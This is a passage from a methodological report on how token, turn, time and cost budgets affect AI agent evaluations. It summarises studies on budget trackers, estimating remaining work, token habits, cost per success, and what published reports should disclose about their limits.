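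On customer-service tasks, the agent without the budget tracker scored 59.0% whether the limit was 30 or 50 calls. It used fewer than seven calls on average, so the limit had no visible effect. Adding the tracker still raised the score at 50 calls to 63.2%. That could be chance, or it could come from the advice that accompanies the tracker's count. In the web search version, the instructions recommend three to five varied queries at a time while at least 70% of the budget remains, and a single focused query once less than 30% is left. The experiments don't test the advice and the count separately.

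### Estimating how much work remains

To pace itself, an agent also has to judge how much work is left. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this judgment separately from the ability to do the task. They recorded each run without a budget constraint, then replayed it to the same model one turn at a time. At every turn before the last, the model saw the history and its usage so far, and had to either give a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible within the budget.

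For runs that succeeded, let *R* be the amount the agent actually went on to use, and let *L* and *H* be the ends of the predicted range. The score for the estimate is

max(0, 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*) if *L* ≤ *R* ≤ *H*, and 0 otherwise.

If the agent goes on to use 20,000 tokens, a prediction of 18,000 to 22,000 scores 0.8 and one of 15,000 to 25,000 scores 0.5. A prediction of 10,000 to 18,000 scores zero because it doesn't include 20,000, and a prediction of "impossible" also scores zero. A separate F1 score measures how well the model distinguishes runs that will succeed from runs that will fail.

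The researchers tested five models on a box-pushing puzzle, document search, a simulated warehouse and SWE-bench. The SWE-bench results are probably the most relevant to code audits.

| Model | Tasks solved | F1 for predicting success or failure | Ranges that contained the true amount | Average range score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 51.1% | 30.3% | 0.160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 0.130 |
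| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 58.2% | 23.2% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 40.2% | 44.3% | 0.115 |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 0.021 |

The best estimator wasn't the best at solving tasks. GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained the true amount most often, but they were so wide that its average score was below that of both Claude models. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and estimation across the environments. They give that figure for two different measures of estimation, so it is only rough evidence that the link is weak.

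The models tended to be too optimistic. Every model's estimates were too low more often than too high in every environment. In runs that eventually failed, models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even these late warnings have some use. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points, though these figures are calculated from recorded runs. The experiment measures whether a model can estimate its needs when asked, and an agent with a good estimate might still not act on it. Estimating is harder in a blind code audit, because the agent doesn't know how many flaws there are to find.

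How well a model adapts to a budget seems to depend a good deal on its training. *Engagement Process* (2026) tested two models whose training rewarded only correctness. When the prompt asked for an immediate answer, which the paper treated as a budget of 1,000 tokens, both models got about 78% of the problems right, but only 28.4% of one model's answers and 3.7% of the other's were both correct and within the budget.

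### One budget for six problems

An audit with a shared budget also requires the agent to choose between leads. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler version of this choice by giving agents six problems at once and one budget for all of them. In the version with tools, the budget was 20% or 80% of the number of actions the same model used without a limit, and the agent could see how many actions remained.

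They also ran every problem on its own at several budget levels, five times each. From these runs they worked out which division of the same total budget would have given the most correct answers. The table compares the average number of programming problems the agents solved, out of six, with the average under that division.

| Model | Solved, 20% budget | Best division, 20% budget | Solved, 80% budget | Best division, 80% budget |
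|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

Across all models, subjects and settings, the best division beat the agents in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. But it was chosen using each problem's success rate at every budget level, which no agent could know in advance. Choosing it from only five runs per level also favors lucky results. The gap is therefore an upper estimate of how much agents could gain from better decisions.

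Splitting the budget equally across problems sometimes beat the models too. Without tools and with the 80% budget, it beat three or four of the six models (the paper gives both counts). This comparison also favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the separate runs on it succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

With the tight budget, four of the six models missed problems mainly because they had spent the budget on other problems. With the looser budget, four models missed problems most often because they stopped after partial progress on a problem they had solved when it was the only one. Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 never substantially changed strategy in response to what they saw during a run, even though the remaining budget was visible throughout.

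In a follow-up with three models under the tight budget, Wang and colleagues made the agent look briefly at every problem before spending a second action on any. All three models solved more programming problems, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 2.60 to 4.10. The rule sometimes lowered scores in mathematics and abstract reasoning. The researchers suggest that it works for programming because compiling and testing quickly show which problems deserve more effort. If so, the rule might also help in audits where the agent can run the program.

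### Turn limits and clock deadlines in negotiations

The unit of a limit can matter as much as its size. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. The simulation deducted the time each message would take to speak at 150 words per minute.

Two agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they learned the deadline only at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the seconds remaining. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the agents with the countdown accepted them far more often.

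When the same model had a limit of five to nine turns instead of a deadline, it reached agreement in 98% to 100% of negotiations. The timed negotiations without a countdown lasted about seven messages on average, so the agents in them didn't have much less room to talk. Sehgal and colleagues caution, however, that the comparison is "a diagnostic contrast rather than a matched counterfactual". A turn limit removes the need to estimate time, but it also changes the best strategy, because a long message uses no more of the budget than a short one. The result shows that the agents could negotiate under a tight turn limit, but not that poor time-keeping caused all of the failures under a deadline.

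Later tests make it seem less likely that the agents simply failed to keep track of time. Repeatedly reminding them that the deadline was approaching, without giving a number, led to more deals than the countdown did. In May 2026, the researchers also tried repeating the total time at every turn and instructing the agents to work out the remaining time themselves. The table shows the change in the share of deals, in percentage points, compared with stating the deadline once. Each new condition has its own countdown result because the researchers tested the two conditions separately.

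| Model | Total repeated | Countdown, same test | Agent works out the time | Countdown, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7.3 | +28.0 | +12.4 | +27.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4.4 | +20.7 | +34.0 | +22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | −2.7 | +9.0 | −2.0 | +19.0 |

Working out the time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, but it didn't help GPT-5-mini. Even the countdown made almost no difference for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, which reached deals in 31.3% of negotiations without it and 31.7% with it.

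The benefit also depends on how tight the deadline is. Another version of the simulation did not deduct speaking time and used shorter deadlines to match.

| Deadline | Deals, deadline stated once | Deals, with countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0% | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 1% | 84% |
| 60 seconds | 83% | 96% |
| 120 seconds | 100% | 100% |

With a 15-second deadline, the agents had too little time to reach a deal even if they knew how much time was left, and with 120 seconds they didn't need to hurry. An evaluator who tested only one deadline could conclude that a countdown is almost useless or that it is essential, depending on the deadline.

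### Anthropic's countdown and what it leaves out

Some providers now offer a built-in countdown of the model's remaining budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents a setting that shows Claude how many tokens remain for the current task, so it can pace its work and summarise its findings before the budget runs out. The budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it to finish an action. A separate setting enforces a maximum length for each response, but not for the whole task.

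The countdown includes reasoning, tool calls, tool results and text, but counts each piece only once, even if the scaffold resends it many times. In Anthropic's example, Claude audits a repository in three requests and uses 19,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget. Inspect's default limit also counts the resent history, so the two totals can differ widely in a long run.

Suppose an evaluator set both the countdown and Inspect's limit to 50,000 tokens in the invented audit of the unpacking tool. The run would pass Inspect's limit during its fifth turn, while the countdown still showed about 30,000 tokens left. The agent would stop without a report despite having a clear budget signal. The countdown can match the enforced limit only if both count the same tokens.

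### Ramp's agents never asked for more

Ramp, a company that sells spending-management software, tested a similar countdown on coding agents in *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. GPT-5.4 worked on SWE-bench Verified tasks with a budget of 50,000 tokens. Its prompt included the number of tokens used and remaining, and a warning that the task would fail if the agent exceeded the budget.

Agents from several model families never mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages, and their success rates, spending and number of turns hardly changed. Tying the grade to token use had no visible effect either. The company then added a tool for requesting more budget, but the agents never used it in over 5,000 turns.

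When the scaffold forced a decision at the limit, the agent chose to continue 97% of the time if continuing was the default, and 79% of the time if the prompt presented both options neutrally. Ramp concludes that a separate system should control spending. In its own test of this approach, six models looked at a snapshot of the work on each of 100 tasks and judged whether more budget would lead to success. The right answer was yes for half the tasks, and the models were correct on 49% to 67% of them. When the prompt included the true chance of success, all six were always correct, so the difficulty lay in estimating that chance, much as in the experiments by Lin and colleagues.

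This is a company's report of its own experiment, and its conclusion suits the products the company sells. It gives no figures to support its claim that success rates and spending didn't change. It also claims that four of the six models approved more spending in almost every case, but its published accuracy figures imply that they did so only 53% to 59% of the time. The models' failure to mention the budget is also weak evidence that they ignored it, since a model can take a number into account without mentioning it.

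### Why the findings conflict

The sharpest conflict is between Ramp's result and the coding result of Liu and colleagues. One found no effect and the other found a gain of 18.6 points, although both studies used SWE-bench Verified and the same minimal scaffold, mini-swe-agent, and showed the agent a running count.

Their signals differed in at least two ways. The Budget Tracker counted tool calls, which an agent chooses one at a time, while Ramp's counter showed tokens, which are hard to predict before a response is finished. The tracker also told the agent what to do at each budget level, while Ramp's prompt only warned of the consequences. In the negotiations, the urgency reminder also worked better than an exact number, which suggests that some agents see the budget but don't work out what to do about it.

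Advice may not always be necessary. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) added only a count of the commands used, because agents without it tended to explore until the budget ran out and submit nothing. This was observed while setting up a benchmark, not in a controlled test, but it fits the idea that agents handle a count of actions better than a count of tokens. A visible count is not always enough, since some models in *CodeClash* (2025) often run out of turns even though they are shown their steps and spending.

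The studies also used different models. Liu and colleagues tested coding with a single Gemini model, while Ramp's main agent was GPT-5.4. In the negotiations, the same signal helped some models a lot and others not at all, so an evaluator can't assume that a countdown doesn't favor some models over others, even if they all see the same one. If the countdown is built in, some models may not see it. Anthropic's works with Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 but not with Sonnet 5, and a model from another provider would need a countdown from the scaffold.

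## How to compare models with different token habits

Two agents that see the same countdown may still need very different amounts of the budget for the same task. A model's token habits are how much it tends to read, reason, write and call tools on a given task. If two models have different habits, giving them equal tokens usually gives them unequal time, turns and money, so the evaluator has to choose which of the four to hold equal.

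### How large the differences are

Bhadra recorded what seven models used on GateTruth's eight agentic tasks, in which an agent improves or repairs a chip design. The table gives each model's median use per task, the number of tasks on which it met the objective, and the total cost of its eight runs.

| Model | Tokens | Tool calls | Seconds | Objectives met, of 8 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
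| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25,071 | 7.5 | 57 | 5 | $1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145,978 | 23 | 166 | 3 | $4.16 |
| GPT-5 | 155,432 | 24.5 | 417 | 1 | $3.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 207,686 | 28 | 112 | 0 | $2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200,891 | 34.5 | 656 | 0 | $6.59 |
| GPT-5-mini | 128,306 | 14.5 | 200 | 0 | $0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,108 | 5 | 9 | 0 | $0.04 |

Haiku's median token use was more than eight times that of Opus. The gap between two models also depends on the unit. Haiku and Gemini used about the same number of tokens, but Gemini took almost six times as long. GPT-5-mini used five times as many tokens as Opus and twice as many calls, but cost less than a third as much. Low use doesn't always mean a model is efficient. Llama used almost nothing and probably gave up early, as Bhadra suggests.

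These medians are a rough guide to the models' habits. Each model had only one run per task, and 31 of the 56 runs went over their token budgets, so the heavier users might have used more with larger budgets. The scaffold also didn't tell agents which files existed. Agents failed in 80 of 110 attempts to open a file, mostly because they had to guess the names, and 38 runs never opened one. A better scaffold would have saved some tokens.

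A larger study gives firmer evidence that the differences come from the models themselves. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified, all in the OpenHands scaffold. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The models ranked in the same order by token use on the 230 tasks they all solved and on the 100 they all failed, so harder problems alone don't explain why some models used more tokens.

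The models' token use differed more on tasks that they all failed than on tasks that they all solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the failed tasks than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. A token cap would therefore shorten Kimi-K2's failed runs much more than GPT-5's.

Token use also varies between runs of the same model. Across four runs on the same task, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the second fewest, then levelled off. A higher cap may still help, because the agents determined how long these runs lasted, and a run may be long because the agent is struggling.

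### Where token habits come from

Token counts differ between models partly because each model family has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The number of characters per token differed by about 20% to 50% for most kinds, including Python code, and by 100% for digits and emojis. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) found a smaller spread for code, with the highest count 9% to 21% above the lowest, depending on the programming language.

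If one tokenizer averages 4 characters per token and another 3.2, a million tokens cover 4 million characters of source code with the first and 3.2 million with the second. That difference could decide a close comparison under a token cap, but it explains very little of an eightfold gap. An evaluator can correct for it by counting characters or by recounting all the text with one reference tokenizer, but neither method works for reasoning that the provider hides.

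Hidden reasoning can cause much larger gaps. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), eight models answered short prompts with a few emojis. On the Bangla prompts, Grok-4-Fast used 124 output tokens per emoji and the other seven used 1.4 to 4.4, because the provider's count includes reasoning. A comparison by billed output would mostly have reflected the models' reasoning settings. The same model can have quite different token habits at low and high reasoning effort, so a comparison should treat the two settings as separate entries.

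Agents often return to the same material, which adds to their token use. In the study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 opened and changed fewer files than the heavy token users did. About half of the heavy users' file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) found that GPT-4o used about five times as many tokens per run as Claude. On failed runs, GPT-4o seems to have inspected the same values again, rerun loops after small fixes and carried long error messages forward. The paper infers this from totals and submissions, without step-by-step command logs.

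The number of input tokens a file adds also depends on how many turns follow, because the scaffold resends the history each turn. If an agent opens a 10,000-token file in turn 5 of a 60-turn run, the file adds 550,000 input tokens over the remaining 55 turns. If it opens the file in turn 55, the file adds 50,000. An agent that works in small steps takes more turns, so each file it reads early adds more input tokens.

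Some token habits come from the scaffold. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) had models look for errors in records of other agents' work, in a bare set-up and in two coding scaffolds. The table shows the average number of tokens per record.

| Model | Bare | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5,649 | 12,522 | 28,106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5,988 | 11,136 | 18,576 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11,182 | 18,965 | 25,072 |
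| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14,307 | 26,503 | 41,036 |

DeepSeek used five times as many tokens in Claude Code as in the bare set-up, while Gemini used 2.2 times as many. DeepSeek used fewer tokens than Gemini in Codex but more in Claude Code. An evaluator can't assume that token habits measured in one scaffold carry over to another.

### Five ways to make a comparison equal

Each way of setting the budget answers a different question.

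| What the evaluator holds equal | Question it answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Which model does more with the same amount of text? | Prices, speed and differences between tokenizers |
| Turns | Which model does more in the same number of steps? | How much each step contains |
| Time | Which model does more before a deadline? | How much of the speed comes from the provider and the hardware |
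| Money | Which model does more for the same price? | Whether the advantage comes from the model or from the price list |
| Nothing, as each model runs until its score stops rising | Which model can do more if budget is no obstacle? | How much more one model spent to get there |

The answers can easily conflict. Suppose model A scores 40%, 44% and 45% with 1, 4 and 16 million tokens per task, while model B scores 20%, 42% and 60%. A costs $8 per million tokens and uses 40,000 tokens per turn and 4 million per hour. B costs $2 per million tokens and uses 160,000 tokens per turn and 1 million per hour.

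| Each model gets | A's tokens | A's score | B's tokens | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 1 million | 40% | 1 million | 20% | A |
| 4 million tokens | 4 million | 44% | 4 million | 42% | A |
| 16 million tokens | 16 million | 45% | 16 million | 60% | B |
| 100 turns | 4 million | 44% | 16 million | 60% | B |
| One hour | 4 million | 44% | 1 million | 20% | A |
| $8 | 1 million | 40% | 4 million | 42% | B |

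All six rows come from the same two success curves, which cross somewhere between 4 and 16 million tokens. A reader who saw only the first row would think that B was half as capable as A. The third row alone does not show that A is the better choice for a job that has to finish within an hour. Real models' curves also cross. In *ScienceIDE*, Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes.

The table doesn't show how the models compare at their plateaus. A has nearly levelled off, since four times the tokens added only one point, but B gained 18 points over the same range and may still be rising, so its 60% is a lower bound on its plateau score. To finish the comparison, the evaluator would have to give B more tokens than A, because the question is how well each model does at its own plateau. The evaluator should decide in advance when a curve counts as flat, to avoid extending the runs until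 the preferred model wins.

Equal money seems the most natural basis for a company choosing an audit tool, because the company pays in dollars, however many tokens they buy. The plateau is more relevant for judging what a model could do for a well-funded attacker. Equal turns are the hardest to defend as a main basis, since nobody outside the evaluation has a budget of turns.

### Weighted tokens and changing prices

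A plain token count includes many cached tokens, for which Anthropic and OpenAI charge only about a tenth as much as for fresh input, as *Agentic-imodels* (2026) notes. *Agent in a Bottle* therefore uses a weighted count:

weighted tokens = uncached input + 0.1 × cached input + 2 × output.

The hypothetical audit of the unpacking tool used 21,000 uncached input tokens, 57,500 cached input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. With cached input weighted at 0.1 and output at 2, its total is 21,000 + 5,750 + 10,000 = 36,750, compared with an unweighted total of 83,500.

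Weighting removes much of the penalty for resending history, but two runs with the same weighted total can still differ in cost. The next table uses the example prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 from the first section.

| Run | Uncached input | Cached input | Output | Plain total | Weighted total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly reads | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,110,000 | 220,000 | $0.40 |
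| Writes a lot | 50,000 | 200,000 | 75,000 | 325,000 | 220,000 | $0.87 |

The second run costs more than twice as much because an output token is priced at five times an input token, but the formula gives it only twice the weight. Other weights would fit these prices better, but they wouldn't fit every provider's. *Token-as-a-Utility* cites published price lists in which output costs from 1 to 25 times as much as input. The cost of computing varies too. For one model on one graphics processor, the paper calculates that the cost of an output token relative to an input token falls by a factor of 22.5 as the server goes from handling one request to handling 70 at once.

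No set of weights can therefore be right for every model and server. But fixed weights stay the same when a provider changes its prices, so an evaluator can still compare next year's results with this year's.

In *Agent in a Bottle*, every agent had 5 million weighted tokens and 10 hours to label millions of records, for example by writing a program or training a small model. The average cost per run ranged from $0.22 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to $29.02 for Claude Opus 5. The range is only partly due to prices, because some agents stopped early. In one run, Flash-Lite read the first 49 records, concluded there were no others, and stopped with almost all of its budget unused.

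Opus 5 had the best average result, closing 42% of the gap between uninformative and perfect answers. GLM 5.3 Flash closed 39% for 81 cents. At equal weighted tokens, Opus 5 is slightly ahead, but for most buyers GLM 5.3 Flash would be much better value. The paper adds that such conclusions depend on the prices providers set.

The shared budget also limited some models more than others. It ended 21 of the 60 runs, and the researchers repeated those 21 without enforcing it. Opus 5's score for detecting AI-written text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.713 to 0.929. Gemini 3.1 Pro had led that task under the budget with 0.822. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on another task. But 48 of the 60 runs had originally scored clearly below what the same model achieves when it labels each record directly, and 47 still did after the reruns.

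Comparisons in dollars go out of date when prices change. If A's provider cut its price from $8 to $2 per million tokens, $8 would buy 4 million tokens of either model, and A would lead by 44% to 42% instead of trailing by 40% to 42%, even though neither model had changed. The security-audit comparison of GPT-4o and Claude also depends on prices. GPT-4o used about five times as many tokens as Claude but cost only 2.25 times as much, and a new price list would change the cost ratio but not the token ratio. An evaluator who has kept the counts of uncached, cached and output tokens can recalculate the cost when prices change.

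### Cost per success

An equal-money comparison looks at scores at the same spending per attempt. Cost per success is the average amount spent for each success, including spending on failed attempts. According to AISI, Irregular proposed this measure for judging whether a cyber attack is economically feasible. In the invented example below, cost per success falls and then rises as the cap increases, as Irregular found when it raised the turn limit. An agent makes 100 attempts at a hard task at $2 per million tokens, and each attempt ends when it succeeds or reaches the cap. For simplicity, every success comes exactly at one of the caps in the table.

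| Cap (million tokens) | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 2 | 8 | $398 | $50 | $28 |
| 4 | 24 | $766 | $32 | $23 |
| 8 | 30 | $1,374 | $46 | $101 |
| 16 | 32 | $2,494 | $78 | $560 |
| 32 | 33 | $4,670 | $142 | $2,176 |

The last column shows why the average turns upward: after 4 million tokens, each additional success costs more than the average so far.

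AISI and Irregular suggest that finding the lowest point of the curve helps evaluators estimate capability without overspending. That seems right for estimating the cost of an attack, but less so for estimating the most a model can do. In the example, the cheapest cap is 4 million tokens, and a test that stopped there would miss 9 of the 33 successes. If a dangerous model could do the task, missing those nine may matter much more than the money saved.

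On GateTruth's agentic tasks, Opus cost $0.33 per success, Sonnet $1.39 and GPT-5 $3.96. GPT-5 had only one success, so a different result on a single run would change its figure substantially. The other four models had no successes, so their cost per success is undefined, even though their runs cost from $0.04 to $6.59.

Cost per success can also favor a weak model. Bhadra tested the same models on 60 simpler tasks, where the models wrote chip designs from descriptions. Llama 4 Maverick passed 22 of these for less than 3 cents, or about 0.12 cents per success. GPT-5 passed 43 for $2.32, or 5.4 cents per success. Llama was about 44 times cheaper per success but solved the fewest tasks of all seven models. Cost per success is therefore most useful for comparing models that solve the same tasks, or when reported alongside the number of tasks each model solved.

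### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator can also split a fixed budget of 10 million tokens in different ways, such as one run of 10 million or ten independent runs of 1 million. In David and Gervais's study, three independent agents found more flaws than a single agent but cost three times as much. McFadyen and colleagues instead kept the total number of tokens equal.

They counted a task as solved if any of the runs succeeded. If a short run solves a task with probability *q*, ten independent short runs solve it with probability

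1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>10</sup>.

Suppose one long run would solve the task 30% of the time, and the same budget could instead be split into ten short runs. Splitting is better if each short run succeeds more than about 3.5% of the time. At a 5% success rate, at least one of the ten succeeds 40% of the time, compared with 18% at a 2% success rate. If the task can't be done in a tenth of the budget, all ten short runs will fail.

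The researchers didn't run new tests for this. They took their existing long runs, cut them off at the smaller budgets and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen runs had succeeded. If *c* of a task's *n* runs succeeded within the smaller budget, that chance is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 3 successes in 10 runs, two randomly chosen runs include at least one success 53% of the time. The table shows the averages across six models at the full budget, and the total budget at which ten short runs began to do better.

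| Benchmark | Full budget (tokens) | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten short runs better from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

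Splitting helped most on the two benchmarks where the model has no tools and can give a complete answer in a few thousand tokens. On the other three, each run has to explore an environment or develop a program, so a short run often ends too early. A code audit is probably more like these three, because every new run has to explore the repository again.

Newer models tended to gain less from splitting one long run into several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues attribute this to newer models getting more out of a single long run. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 even did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, as did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench.

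A second likely reason is that restarts help most when a model could succeed but often doesn't, and newer models are more reliable on tasks within their reach. If a model solves a task in 30% of short runs, ten runs raise its chance of solving it at least once to 97%, a gain of 67 points. If it already succeeds 90% of the time, it can gain at most 10 points. Both explanations rest on only six models, and the trend on SWE-Bench Pro was weak.

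Splitting the budget into several runs therefore tends to help older models catch up, while a single long run favors newer ones. Splitting also helps only if someone can recognise the successful run. In an audit with proof scoring, a crash identifies it. With written findings, ten runs produce ten reports, and a person may have to sort through all their false findings to find the successful one.

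### The case for one low budget

An evaluator might prefer to give every model the same small token budget and publish one number, which keeps results comparable and costs much less. With 100 tasks and five runs each, a cap of 2.5 million tokens per run limits the evaluation to 1.25 billion tokens, compared with 25 billion at a cap of 50 million.

The evaluator can also use the saved tokens for more runs. The maximum token use of five runs at the higher cap would be enough for 100 runs at the lower one. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time on a task, the standard error of the measured rate is about 20 points with five runs and less than 5 with 100. The low-budget score is then much more precise, but it only measures how often the agent succeeds within the smaller budget.

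That narrower question can be worth asking. McFadyen and colleagues, who argue for large budgets, say that low-budget results show how accessible an ability is and what people with less money could misuse it for. Low budgets also capture some progress. On all six benchmarks for which the researchers measured this, newer models tended to need fewer tokens than older ones to pass a 5% success rate. Bhadra argues, more practically, that an agent that succeeds only with an unlimited budget hasn't proved useful.

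The main objection to a single low-budget score is that it mixes efficiency with ability. B's 20% at 1 million tokens could mean that B is weak, or that it is strong but needs more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations of models over a wide range of matched budgets.

Bhadra ran into this problem with GateTruth's 60 simpler tasks. In the first run, every model could write at most 4,096 tokens per task. GPT-5 returned no usable code on 22 tasks, passed 28 and came fifth of seven. Eight days later, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, it returned code every time, passed 43 and came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also hit the lower limit, rose from 16 passes to 28, while the four models that had never reached it changed by at most three passes. Bhadra concludes that a budget which cuts off only some models "measures verbosity as much as capability".

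The change in the token limit is the most plausible explanation for the higher scores, because the model that had most often run out of tokens gained the most. The providers may also have updated the models between the two campaigns. Bhadra had also made the software that extracts code from responses stricter, but that couldn't have raised any scores.

The argument about poorly funded users also has a weakness, because such users lack money, and a token cap is a poor substitute for a spending cap. Someone with $8 could buy 1 million tokens of model A or 4 million of model B. A test that gave both models 1 million tokens would put A ahead, 40% to 20%, but B would do slightly better for that user with the 4 million tokens they could buy.

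## What a report should say about budgets

Readers can judge a result only if the report states the budget limits, whichever basis of comparison the evaluator chooses. Many published evaluations omit these limits, so readers often can't tell whether one model had 30 times the budget of another.

### How often published evaluations state their limits

McFadyen and colleagues surveyed how other evaluators had run the benchmarks in their study. They collected 89 set-ups from benchmark papers, developers' announcements, model documentation and leaderboards.

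| Setting | Sources that don't state it |
|---|---|
| Token limit | 69% |
| Turn limit | 93% |
| Time limit | 77% |
| Cost limit | 93% |
| Submissions allowed per run | 46% |
| Runs per task | 56% |

The survey calculates its percentages from 61 sources, but its full list has 60 entries. Using 60 instead changes no percentage by more than two points. Some sources are listed twice because they report two benchmarks, so the list contains fewer than 60 separate documents.

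The figure for time limits is probably too low. Of the 14 entries that give a time limit, eight give only Epoch AI's 30-second limit on each tool call in FrontierMath. The other six, all for Terminal-Bench, give a limit on the whole run. Counting only those six, 90% of the entries give no limit on the whole run.

If a report doesn't mention a turn limit, readers can't tell whether the evaluator set none or set one and didn't report it. A report should therefore say so when there was no limit. The paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, for example, states that its evaluation had no token cap and no hard turn cap.

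The gap is most serious for SWE-Bench Pro, where 17 of the 20 entries state no limit on tokens, turns, time or money. The benchmark's own paper states limits of 50 turns and $2, and Scale AI's leaderboard states limits of 50 to 250 turns. A run of 250 turns takes an estimated 34 times as many tokens as a run of 50, so two scores on this benchmark could come from very different budgets. AISI hasn't always stated its limits either. The list gives none of the four for its 2024 reports on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

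### Why a report needs the reason each run stopped

Readers need to know how many runs each limit ended, because even a full list of limits doesn't show how much they affected the score. McFadyen and colleagues published these figures for their own runs. The table covers the runs in which agents learned whether each answer was correct. Its last column adds together the runs that succeeded and those that used up their tokens.

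| Benchmark | Succeeded | Stopped for repeating an answer | Ran out of tokens | Highest score more tokens could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 69.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 79.0% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 69.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 53.7% |

The scores on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench differ by only 3 points, but a larger token budget could have added up to 13 points on Terminal-Bench and almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro. This assumes that the agents stopped for repeating themselves would have failed even if they had been allowed to continue. The repetition check is also a limit, so a report should separately count the runs that the check ended.

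Without feedback, 34.5% of Terminal-Bench runs and 7.9% of SWE-Bench Pro runs used up their tokens, but some of these runs may have succeeded. An agent that gets no feedback doesn't know when it has succeeded, so it may submit a correct answer and then keep working until it reaches the cap. The published figures don't separate these runs from the ones that failed.

A report has to give the reasons for stopping separately for successful and failed runs, because the difference can change the conclusion. Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed and 35 reach the token limit. If all 35 had already succeeded, a larger budget wouldn't raise the score, but if none had, it could raise the score from 60% to 95%.

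### The fields a report needs

| Field | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Every limit on a run, a response or a command, its unit, and whether the software enforced it | Readers blame a limit that never applied, or miss the one that did |
| Token count | Whether it includes cached input, reasoning, summaries and calls to helper models | The same number describes budgets of very different sizes |
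| Stages | The limit for each stage, and whether unused budget carries over | A poor division of the budget looks like a weak model |
| Budget signal | What the agent knew about its limits, when, and in which unit | Readers compare an agent that could plan ahead with one that couldn't |
| Model | Exact version, provider and reasoning effort | Readers credit the model with the effect of a setting |
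| Scaffold | Version, prompts, tools, and how it shortens old history | Nobody can repeat the test, and a software update looks like progress |
| Hardware | Processors, memory, and how many runs shared them | Slow builds and killed containers look like failures of ability |
| Attempts | Runs per task, submissions per run, and any feedback from the grader | The best of ten runs looks like the result of one |
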